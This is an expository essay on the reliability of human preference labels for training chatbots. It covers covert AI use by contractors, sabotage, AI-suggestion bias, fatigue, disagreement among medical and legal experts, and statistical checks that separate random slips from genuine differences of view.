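A labeller in a hurry can also ask a chatbot to do the work. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. The report draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. Together, these projects can involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the surest way to get removed. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

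A chatbot's choices are a poor substitute for human judgement in preference labels. They can also make the data look more reliable than it is, because labellers who secretly consult the same chatbot tend to agree.

One of the documents tells reviewers how to catch contractors who use AI. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable, or any other AI, including Grammarly. They should look for several signs across a contractor's work, such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, instead of relying on one clue. They must not explain their suspicions to the contractor, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

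That reason is sensible, but the secrecy causes problems. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labellers use AI, and reviewers correctly suspect 40 of them. If they also wrongly suspect 5% of the honest labellers, that adds about 48 people, so more than half of the suspects are innocent and none of them knows what to correct. One contractor told Cox that when colleagues post an example on Slack and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, but this is only the colleagues' opinion, which nobody in the account tested. Honest labellers who hear rumours about the signs of AI use may start to write clumsier explanations or wait before they submit. In the union report, Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, makes a similar complaint about unexplained suspensions, which she says punish good workers to stop scammers.

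Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that it hires people for their expertise and judgement, that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said it immediately removes experts from a project once it confirms they used AI.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they either chose at random without concentrating or deliberately picked the worst response. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The arithmetic partly supports them. If 80% of careful labels favour response A, and 5% of labellers choose at random, A's share falls to 78.5%. If that 5% always pick the response they think is worse, and their judgement is otherwise like everyone else's, A's share falls to 77%. A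 still leads in both cases. Sabotage would do more damage if it were coordinated or concentrated on a few prompts. One person's account can't show how common it is.

Random choice and sabotage would look different in a project's records. Someone who chooses at random should give the correct answer on about half of two-option gold items and often answer repeated items differently. A saboteur should give the correct answer on almost no gold items but answer repeated items consistently. A project that checked only for consistency might therefore rate the saboteur as one of its best workers.

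Secret AI use is harder to detect. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), people labelled posts about well-being. The researchers prohibited AI, blocked known browser-based AI agents and flagged participants who selected and copied text. They also put three attention checks in each set of 30 posts, telling participants which label to choose, and excluded anyone who failed two. Such checks catch people who don't read, but a chatbot that receives the whole post can follow the instruction. The copying flag should catch some of those cases, though it could also catch someone looking up a word. The researchers acknowledge that no protocol can fully rule out AI use. Another possible sign is a labeller whose choices match a particular chatbot's far more often than other labellers' do, especially on items where the chatbot is in the minority.

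### Suggestions shown by the project itself

Some project teams deliberately show labellers a model's suggestion, hoping the labellers will work faster and correct the model's mistakes. Peking University's researchers did this with GPT-4 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how AI suggestions affect labels, using 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and tagged each with whichever of 20 themes applied. Five people tagged each excerpt. One group saw no suggestions. Three others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, one group as a plain list, one as a list that disclosed its AI origin, and one as tags already highlighted in the answer form.

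| Result | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested tags that at least 3 of 5 people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested tags that at least 4 of 5 people applied | 24% | 56–65% |
| Suggested tags that all 5 people applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The ranges cover the three formats, of which highlighting raised unanimity the most, to 38%. Disclosing that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful people found them. People with suggestions felt more confident in their answers but were not faster, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as people without suggestions, so they hadn't just stopped reading.

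The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show about the conversations. A majority found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with the plain list.

GPT-4's suggestions also made it look much better at the task. The researchers compared its tags with the crowd's majority tags using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model adds tags that people didn't use or misses ones they did. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the tags of people who worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions.

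People who saw AI suggestions seem to have moved towards the tags of the model they were shown. A further group saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, and Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers used that group's tags. But GPT-4's and Llama's tags matched each other with a score of only 0.62. If both groups had been moving towards the correct tags, they should have moved towards the same ones. GPT-4's suggestions may have been right and taught people to recognise the themes, but that is unlikely to be the full explanation.

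Schroeder and colleagues warn that shared suggestions also raise agreement between labellers. As a hypothetical example, suppose each labeller, working alone, would pick a model's suggested response 60% of the time. Two labellers would then agree on 52% of items. If each instead accepts half of the suggestions without thinking and judges the rest as before, they will each pick the suggested response 80% of the time and agree on 68% of items. If the suggestions favour A and B equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa rises from 0.04 to 0.36, whether or not the suggestions are good.

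AI suggestions may sway labellers less when they choose between two chatbot responses than when they pick from 20 themes, or may sway them more, since a labeller who is torn needs only a small push. The workers also weren't specialists, and the researchers note that experts might resist suggestions better. Still, the effect was large enough that a project using suggestions should assume they affect its labels until it has checked.

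To check whether AI suggestions influence labels, the project can hide them from a random fifth of labellers and compare how often each group picks the suggested response. With a larger budget, it can also show different labellers suggestions from different models and see whether the labels change with the model. Even without an experiment, a sudden shift in labels when the vendor updates the suggesting model would be a warning. If the project wants to keep the suggestions, it can show them only after the labeller has submitted an answer, as PrivacyAlign did with its AI-written analysis.

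### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

Labellers may choose differently because they know their choices will teach a machine. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis have studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they think are unfair, even though accepting any offer above zero would leave them with more money.

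In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from other people and half from an AI. Participants would receive 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an offer of $3 or less cost them at most 15 cents. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. Among the 213 people analyzed, those training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did (p = 0.01). The two groups responded similarly to the fair offers.

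People who rejected unfair offers while training an AI might have wanted better offers for themselves later. In a second experiment with 339 people, the researchers told one group that only other participants would meet the AI. That group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group (p < 0.001). Self-interest therefore can't easily explain the whole effect, though Treiman and colleagues point out that people may have hoped others would return the favour. Some of the difference could also come from feeling watched, because a webcam icon reminded participants about the training and the control group saw no icon.

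Later experiments suggest that the habit can last after the training ends. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people again favoured fairness when they were training an AI. Some played again after the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train anything, and they still rejected unfair offers more often. Each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Kool said in the same piece that people may not have been thinking about the future at all, and could have been "taking the easy way out" by following an instinct to refuse bad offers.

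Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested that idea by reversing the incentive. Participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. Accepting low offers would earn participants money immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. In three experiments, people still rejected unfair offers. This fits intuition better than calculation, although someone who sincerely wanted a fair AI might do the same.

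A similar shift in preference labels is plausible, although these experiments involved tiny stakes and no comparisons of chatbot responses. Suppose a user wants to complain about a train that was 20 minutes late, and one response suggests calling it "nearly an hour". A labeller might use that line themselves but choose the honest response because they don't want to teach an AI to lie. Their label is good if the instructions are to judge how the chatbot should behave, but biased if the goal is to predict what users will choose.

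To detect this effect, a project needs an outside group that judges the same pairs without hearing about AI training, for example in a survey about writing. Comparing the project's own labellers with each other won't work, because they all know what the labels are for. The two groups should be different people, because the 2024 results suggest that someone who has trained an AI may carry the habit into the survey. If the groups differ mainly on prompts about honesty, fairness or harm, that would suggest the labellers are setting an example for the AI, whereas a gap on every type of prompt would more likely come from other differences between the groups.

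### Changes during a session

A labeller's judgements may change over a shift. After reading 40 conversations about grief, someone might start to favour gentler responses, or might lose patience with them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that long or distressing work pushes labellers towards responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. They set out a plan for testing this but do not measure the effect, and most of the evidence they cite on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

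They use a simple formula to show how far strain would bias the labels:

observed share = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the share of labels that would favour the sympathetic response if no labeller were strained, f is the fraction of labels made under strain, and δ is how much strain raises the chance of choosing that response. If a fifth of labels are made under strain and strain raises that chance by 15 percentage points, the observed share rises by three points, for instance from 50% to 53%.

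In the Bradley-Terry formula, a move from 50% to 53% gives the sympathetic response a lead of about 0.12 points. Training can magnify this small lead. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the result depends heavily on the strength of that penalty. At a strength of 0.1, in the ideal case, the lead multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other by e^(0.12 / 0.1), or about 3.3. At a strength of 1, it raises the odds by only about 13%.

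Shared working conditions also reduce how much information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. The value of 0.1 is only an example, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say nobody has measured this correlation directly for this kind of work.

They suggest looking for drift within sessions, sudden changes in the labels, and labellers who shift together when the vendor changes a policy or sends more distressing material. The hypothesis would lose support if the labels stayed stable after researchers accounted for topic, model version and changes to the guide. Testing whether the shift grows with a person's exposure requires records of who labelled what and when, which companies rarely publish.

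Annotators can tire even when the material isn't distressing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected fatigue in one of their path experiments, but they hadn't designed the experiment to test for it. A drop in quality late in the day doesn't prove fatigue either, because a dashboard may show the harder items last.

A project can solve that problem by randomly choosing half of the labellers to see a set of comparisons near the start of the session and showing the same set to the rest near the end. Suppose the longer response wins 55% of 400 early labels and 63% of 400 late ones. If the labels are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The project should also swap which response appears first, since tired labellers may favour the one on the left. If labellers agree less late in the session but show no consistent bias, tiredness is probably adding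 noise. If they agree as often as before but start to choose longer responses more, they have more likely settled on length as a shortcut.

Item order can affect ratings even when labellers are not tired. A mediocre response may look good after five terrible ones, particularly when labellers rate responses one at a time. To test for this, a project can show the same response after a weak item to some labellers and after a strong item to others. If the average rating differs between the two groups, the preceding item is affecting the score.

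## When the labellers are doctors, lawyers or other professionals

Developers hire specialists for some labelling work because most people can tell a kind reply from a curt one, but few would notice that a reply recommends twice the safe dose of a medicine. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports pay of $150 an hour or more in a market that includes programmers, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists.

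Specialists can supply knowledge that the designers lack, which Coyne calls evidence. They also bring their profession's idea of a good answer, which may conflict with the guide and may differ between two members of the same profession.

### Three verdicts on one response

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they hit their head on a cupboard yesterday and still have a slight headache, and asks if they need a scan. The chatbot replies that a slight headache is common after a knock to the head and usually passes in a few days, but that the user should go to hospital if they start vomiting, become confused or find the headache getting worse.

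An emergency doctor might call this response unsafe because the chatbot never asked about blood thinners. People who take them can bleed inside the skull after a minor knock, and an emergency doctor has probably treated such cases. A family doctor might rate the same response highly, because most of their patients with a bumped head recover at home. The family doctor may also assume that anyone on blood thinners already knows to get a head injury checked.

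Under the product team's guide, labellers reward short, direct answers and mark down replies that question the user, so the response scores very well. The family doctor's label matches the guide, although the doctor was thinking about patients and the product team about style. The emergency doctor would improve the response by adding a question about blood thinners, which would lower its score. If the emergency doctor follows the guide anyway, the label will leave out the medical knowledge the developer paid for.

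The emergency doctor would not have objected if the user had mentioned being 34 and taking no medicines. Missing details like these are one of the few things researchers have linked to disagreement among doctors.

### How often doctors agree

Doctors can disagree even when they all see the same few numbers. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow who had each rated the same 60 patient cases. Each case consisted of six values, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the consultants used a five-point scale from relatively stable to severely unstable. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.383. The researchers attribute the disagreement to individual judgement, bias and slips, because the consultants were highly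 experienced and understood the task.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care database. The average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.255. Models trained on 60 examples would probably differ somewhat anyway, but the choice of consultant clearly affected the predictions. They also looked for a "super expert" whose labels could serve as the standard for everyone, but did not find one.

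Physicians judged chatbot responses for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 collection of health conversations. They read a conversation, a response and one criterion, then marked whether the response met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had only two graders.

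Agreement was 77.5%, but the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65%. Kappa is therefore about 0.36, close to the figure for the Glasgow consultants. OpenAI reported lower agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common "met" ones.

OpenAI suggested many possible causes, including ambiguous criteria, medical specialty, tolerance for risk and different readings of the instructions. Borgohain and Mariathas tested several of them. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. The criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from physicians' reactions to particular cases or from chance, and the data can't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice.

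Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the user's message lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. Perhaps physicians can agree that a response should admit the evidence is unsettled, but imagine different patients when a detail is missing. But these types of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

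It is still unclear whether emergency doctors and family doctors grade differently. Physicians disagreed on 24.1% of emergency medicine cases and 20.8% of family medicine cases, but these figures are grouped by the question's topic, not the grader's specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of grading within one's own specialty. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

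OpenAI has since produced HealthBench Professional, which *MDIA* (2026) describes as 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots. Answers written by physicians scored 0.437 out of 1. The criteria may include more than a working doctor would normally write down, in which case a doctor could lose more than half the marks for an answer that colleagues would accept in practice.

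### How often lawyers agree

Lawyers and finance professionals seem to agree more readily on what a good answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contains it. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote questions from their work and criteria for grading the answers. The instructions required each criterion to be objective and to cover one point that a grader could mark true or false. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. But when two experts graded the same responses on 101 tasks, their kappa was 0.589. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 93.9%, unlike kappa, isn't corrected for chance, and approving someone else's sensible criterion is easy.

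Training in the relevant law doesn't remove the disagreement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training attended a session on the EU's AI Act and then rated whether descriptions of AI systems complied with it, with three people rating each description. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The researchers thought the disagreement probably came from the subjectivity of legal judgement.

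Judging an answer in parts can help experts agree on some questions. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports an experiment in which two legal experts judged answers as a whole, then point by point after software had divided them. Agreement on correctness rose by 11%, but agreement on relevance stayed low. Lawyers can look up what a statute requires, but their judgments of relevance depend on what they think the client needs.

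The largest of these experiments with practising lawyers gives reason to doubt that experts are immune to ordinary labelling biases. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers chose between pairs of documents that an AI model had written for 30 legal tasks, under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. The researchers did not allow ties and asked the lawyers to follow even a slight preference, "even if it feels like a coin toss".

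The lawyers' choices matched the majority choice among their colleagues 66.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This figure is a little hard to interpret because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, so it measures agreement about the three quality levels. Some lawyers scored identical documents against a list of criteria, with moderate reliability (0.442).

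In 99.3% of the comparisons, the document that the researchers intended to be better was also longer. They therefore had the AI model rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent documents won 70.3% of the original comparisons but only 43.7% after the change. The rewriting may have added useful analysis, which could justify some of the drop. But the lawyers typically spent less than two minutes on a comparison, and at least some of them very likely used length as a shortcut.

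### Working to a client's rules

Suppose a labelling guide asks for confident, concise answers, and a journalist is comparing two responses. One says that a minister resigned over a scandal. The other attributes that reason to two officials and adds that the minister denies it. The journalist would probably prefer the second, because journalists normally say who gave such a reason, but the guide's wording favours the shorter one.

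First-hand accounts of such conflicts are hard to find. Gretel Kahn interviewed four freelance journalists in Canada, India, Germany and the United States for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. None of the four described a client's rule that went against a journalistic norm.

Two of them found that their professional habits suited the client. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and described the job as "being an editor of a robot". She checked sources, corrected unnatural phrasing and traced how Grok had come to make up facts about politics and crime. Bettina Blass worked for a German start-up whose software turns press releases into news articles. She wrote rules to teach it the inverted pyramid, the convention of putting the most important facts first.

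The other two found little use for their training, so a company can hire journalists for work that doesn't draw on their judgement as journalists. Darius Osborne, who checked AI-generated videos for Meta, said he felt he wasn't using journalism skills at all. Bisma Farooq, who was paid by the task to anonymise images and label languages, felt that her creativity and thinking suffered.

Four interviews are too few to show that conflicts are rare, particularly as much of this work did not involve comparing responses. Professionals may also keep their objections to themselves. Bianet describes a market in which "even the most elite workers become expendable cogs", and a reviewer's power to reject work affects lawyers much as it affects other workers. The closest example to a direct clash is the former Outlier worker's complaint about a reviewer who had no expertise in business.

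### Selecting for judgement or training to one standard

A project can recruit experts for their own judgement, or it can train them all to apply the company's standard.

The best reason to rely on professionals' judgement is that the company doesn't know everything a good answer needs. If nobody on the product team thought of blood thinners, the labelling guide will have no rule about them, and a doctor who scores only what the guide lists may stop looking for such problems. Training also makes agreement less informative. If ten doctors independently object to the same omission, it probably matters, but if the company trained all ten to look for it, their agreement mainly shows that the training worked.

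However, a chatbot's safety shouldn't depend on which three psychiatrists were available. A developer that relies on a small panel's own judgement will build that panel's habits into the model, and the Glasgow results suggest that a different panel could have produced a noticeably different model. With a common standard, the company can at least decide what it wants and check whether labellers are applying that standard.

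Two studies of how chatbots respond to people in distress seem to support opposite choices. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, trained clinicians to use one detailed form. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave psychiatrists a shared rubric and later interviewed them about their reasoning.

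| | Bentley and colleagues | Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Six clinicians at one company | Three psychiatrists with different approaches |
| Material | 90 simulated conversations | 360 single responses |
| Instructions | 30 defined items, leading to one of four ratings on each of five aspects of safety | Eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions |
| Preparation | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations | One 90-minute calibration session |
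| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | 0.147 |

The gap is very large, but training is only one of many differences between the studies. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the form, so they may have shared a view of good care before the training began. The conversations they rated also ranged widely in quality, with 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the most harmful. Raters agree more easily when good and bad examples are far apart. Regular feedback probably wasn't decisive, since alpha was already 0.81 for the first 30 conversations.

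In an earlier trial of the same safety test, 15 clinicians matched each other on only 36% to 48% of ratings, depending on the aspect of safety (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025). Agreement was far higher in the later result. A clearer form and more training plausibly helped, but the conversations and the group of clinicians had also changed.

Even the trained clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply. All three raters gave the same rating in about 75% of cases. When two clinicians differed, the most common pair of ratings was "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The form partly explains this. A single serious fault determined the whole rating, so two clinicians could agree on nearly everything and still give opposite ratings because they disagreed about one item.

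Jafari and colleagues traced much of the psychiatrists' disagreement to three clinical outlooks. One psychiatrist asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a cold but safe reply would make the person close the chat and never try again. The third gave the most weight to the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know.

The psychiatrists disagreed most over whether chatbots were clear about their own limits. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5, because a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Of the responses the first gave a 4, the third gave 96% a 2, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's opinion.

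Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion couldn't resolve this, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. That is true if the goal is to collect each psychiatrist's own opinion. But a company that wants a consistent standard could decide whether the reminder is compulsory, and both psychiatrists could apply that rule even if they disagreed with it. Their disagreement about cold replies would be harder to settle this way, because no short rule specifies how much warmth makes up for a missing warning.

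Jafari and colleagues' main measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation, was only 0.269 overall. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses, so it can be low when the responses are of similar quality, even if raters' scores are fairly close. The harm scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers describe 5 as the best score on every scale, yet they interpret the third psychiatrist's harm scores of over 4.7 as a sign that this person saw more danger. If 5 meant the least harm, the third psychiatrist thought the responses were safe but unhelpful. The interviews are still good evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is.

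For most projects, it would make sense to collect the experts' independent judgements before training them. The experts could label the same small batch using only the question, and note anything important that the guide leaves out. The company could then add what was missing, such as blood thinners, and settle matters of policy, such as reminders. After training, the experts would label the batch again. If a doctor now prefers a response they had called dangerous, the company should find out whether the doctor has learned something or is just going along with the training.

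### What expert labels cannot settle

As with the question about combining painkillers, medical knowledge doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable after a knock on the head. Professionals normally often leave such decisions to the person who bears the risk. A lawyer warns a client that a clause is dangerous, and the client decides whether to sign. A patient can go home against a doctor's advice.

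A doctor labelling responses has no patient to ask. If the doctor prefers the response that sends everyone to hospital, the label combines a medical estimate with the doctor's own caution, and the reward model can't separate the two. Hiring more doctors won't help if most of them are more cautious than their patients, or than a patient who would lose a day's pay by going. Jafari and colleagues make a similar point about strict limits on chatbots, which may prevent over-reliance but do the most harm to people with little access to professional care.

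Expert labels also can't show whether a response helped anyone. One of the psychiatrists pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. The labels record a professional's prediction, so a developer has to follow what happens to users to find out if it was right.

Experts can still judge whether a response describes the risk accurately and gives the user enough information to decide. In the head injury case, a doctor could check that the chatbot explains who is at higher risk, including people on blood thinners. But the company, or a public panel if the company has agreed to follow one, should decide how strongly the chatbot urges a reluctant user to go to hospital.

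## Measuring whether disagreement comes from carelessness, the guide or real differences

If two doctors give opposite labels to the chatbot's reply about a bumped head, one of them may have clicked the wrong button. They may also have read a vague rule in the guide differently, or hold medical views that no guide would change. The labels look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Retraining a doctor who understood the task wastes money, and if the project treats a misclick as a medical opinion, it will teach the chatbot the mistake.

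### Why one agreement figure isn't enough

Many projects report a single figure for agreement, sometimes corrected for chance with kappa. That figure depends heavily on which responses the labellers compared. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that agreement rises with the gap in quality between the two responses. In the public collection of summary comparisons they draw on, labellers split 11 to 11 over a pair of summaries about a road trip, but all 22 votes on a pair about dating a married man went to the same summary. The researchers who built the collection agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, where a person wrote one of the summaries.

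The mix of easy and hard pairs can therefore change the agreement rate by itself. At those rates, a project with 80% easy pairs and 20% hard ones would report 77% agreement. If its chatbot improved until 80% of the pairs were hard, agreement would fall to 68% with the same labellers and guide, and a manager who saw only the two figures might well blame the labellers.

When the researchers discussed their choices, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise probably came from people correcting careless mistakes, and some may have come from people deferring to a confident colleague.

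Labellers can also agree closely on a reading that nobody outside the project shares. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recounts how UCLA researchers sorted television shows by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting their labellers to agree and succeeded, but they ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime.

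### Repeating, rewording and reversing

The cheapest test is to show labellers some items a second time without telling them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are enough to expose most people who click at random, since they would match their earlier choice on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Twenty are too few to rank careful labellers, because someone who matches on 17 could have a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

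Asking labellers the same question twice requires no answer key, so it suits matters of taste. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives the example of ice cream, where people may have different favourite flavours but each should name the same one both times. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares repeated questions mathematically with checking labels against an expert's. Repeated questions do better over a wide range of conditions, especially when opinion is close to evenly split, because even a careful labeller will then often disagree with the expert, and a mismatch reveals little about effort.

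A low score on repeats doesn't prove carelessness, though. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries stayed in similar places (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels often changed (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). The expert had designed the scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the changes.

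AI models repeated their labels far more reliably in the same experiment (kappa 0.50 to 0.85), although they relabelled almost immediately rather than months later. Shvets suggests that unusually stable labels may be a sign that a "human" labeller is using AI. The experiment covered only one reader and three myths, which is very little evidence that label stability can detect AI use, but projects should be wary of rewarding people for perfect consistency.

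Labellers who see a pair twice may also remember their first choice, which makes them look more consistent than they are. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes a check that is less affected by memory. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and a project can test this without repeating any pair. A person who clicks at random produces a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of these sets of three responses. A person who has a firm ranking but slips on 8% of choices produces one in about 7.5% of them. The project would need quite a few sets to tell these two people apart, and each prompt would need at least three responses.

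The next test is to ask the same question in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest pairing "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?" They warn against adding a second criterion in one version, such as changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete." If people's choices change with the wording, they may be constructing a preference as they answer.

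This test needs plain repeats as a baseline. Suppose labellers match their earlier choice on 85% of plain repeats and 76% of reworded ones. The rewording then accounts for about nine percentage points of the changed choices, but a project that hadn't run plain repeats would attribute all 24 to it. The test can't show which wording is better, and it won't detect a misunderstanding that occurs with both.

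The project should also reverse the order of the two responses on some repeats, because people often don't know that position sways them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a psychology experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A labeller who always clicks on the left will pick a different response every time the order changes, while one who clicks at random will do so half the time. Reversing the order won't reveal a preference for long or flattering responses, because moving a response doesn't change its length or tone.

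### Gold items, two guides and written reasons

Gold items can identify people who aren't reading or can't apply a clear rule. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked people to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful AI answer would be. The study included three attention checks that told people which range of scores to choose, and it excluded the 8 of 108 people who failed any of them. It also included six clear-cut prompts. The remaining 100 people scored the three harmful ones 92 on average and the three harmless ones 7, so they evidently understood the scale. These averages are much weaker evidence of how carefully people handled the borderline prompts that make up most of the dataset.

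Gold items can be less obvious than their designers thought. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers meant to use 12 items for quality control because earlier labellers had been unanimous about them, but the new labellers gave varied answers. A project that dismissed people over those items might have lost some careful readers, so it makes sense to try gold items on several people who know the guide before using them to judge labellers.

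None of these tests can show that the guide causes the disagreement. To test that, the project can randomly assign labellers to two versions of the guide and give both groups the same items, pay, deadlines and reviewers. A difference in agreement that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the guides. Röttger and colleagues used this design in their experiment on hateful posts.

The number of people in such an experiment matters more than the number of labels. Ten people form 45 pairs, and each person is in nine of them, so one person with unusual judgments affects a fifth of the comparisons, however many items the group labels. The experiment measures agreement, so it can't show which guide is right. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends running a small pilot first and checking the disagreements for faults in the task or the instructions.

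Asking for written reasons can uncover disagreement that the labels don't show. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people who gave the same label had understood the text differently in about 13% of the data. An agreement figure would count those labels as matches.

But people aren't always right about their own reasons. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses and then justify their choices on a separate page. For four of each person's choices, the page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of the 200 cases. One person compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked a response about the planet Venus. After the switch, they praised the other response for its accurate information, although it contained the false claim that Lucifer was a planet.

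Some people whose written reasons matched their original choice still didn't report the switch, so a reason can be sincere even when its author overlooks what is on the screen. The justification page showed only one response. People would probably notice more switches if they could see both, which a labelling tool can easily allow. Even so, a written reason is better treated as evidence to check than as proof of what decided the label.

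### Splitting the disagreement into slips and views

Researchers can estimate how much disagreement comes from random slips by comparing how often labellers agree with themselves on repeated items with how often they agree with each other. Suppose labellers choose A or B, with no ties, and match their own earlier choice on 85% of repeated items, while two different labellers match on 70% of items.

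The simplest model gives every labeller a stable view of every pair. Each time they label it, they record the opposite of that view with probability e. They will match themselves if they slip on neither occasion or on both:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.85

Multiplying this out gives 2e² − 2e + 0.15 = 0, so e is about 0.08, which means about 8% of labels are slips.

Two labellers who hold the same view of a pair will also match 85% of the time, by the same calculation. Two who hold opposite views will match only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 2e(1 − e), or 15%, of the time. If d is the share of pairs on which their stable views differ, then:

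0.85(1 − d) + 0.15d = 0.70

This simplifies to 0.85 − 0.70d = 0.70, so d = 0.15 / 0.70, or about 21%. For any self-agreement s and agreement between labellers a, the formula is d = (s − a) / (2s − 1).

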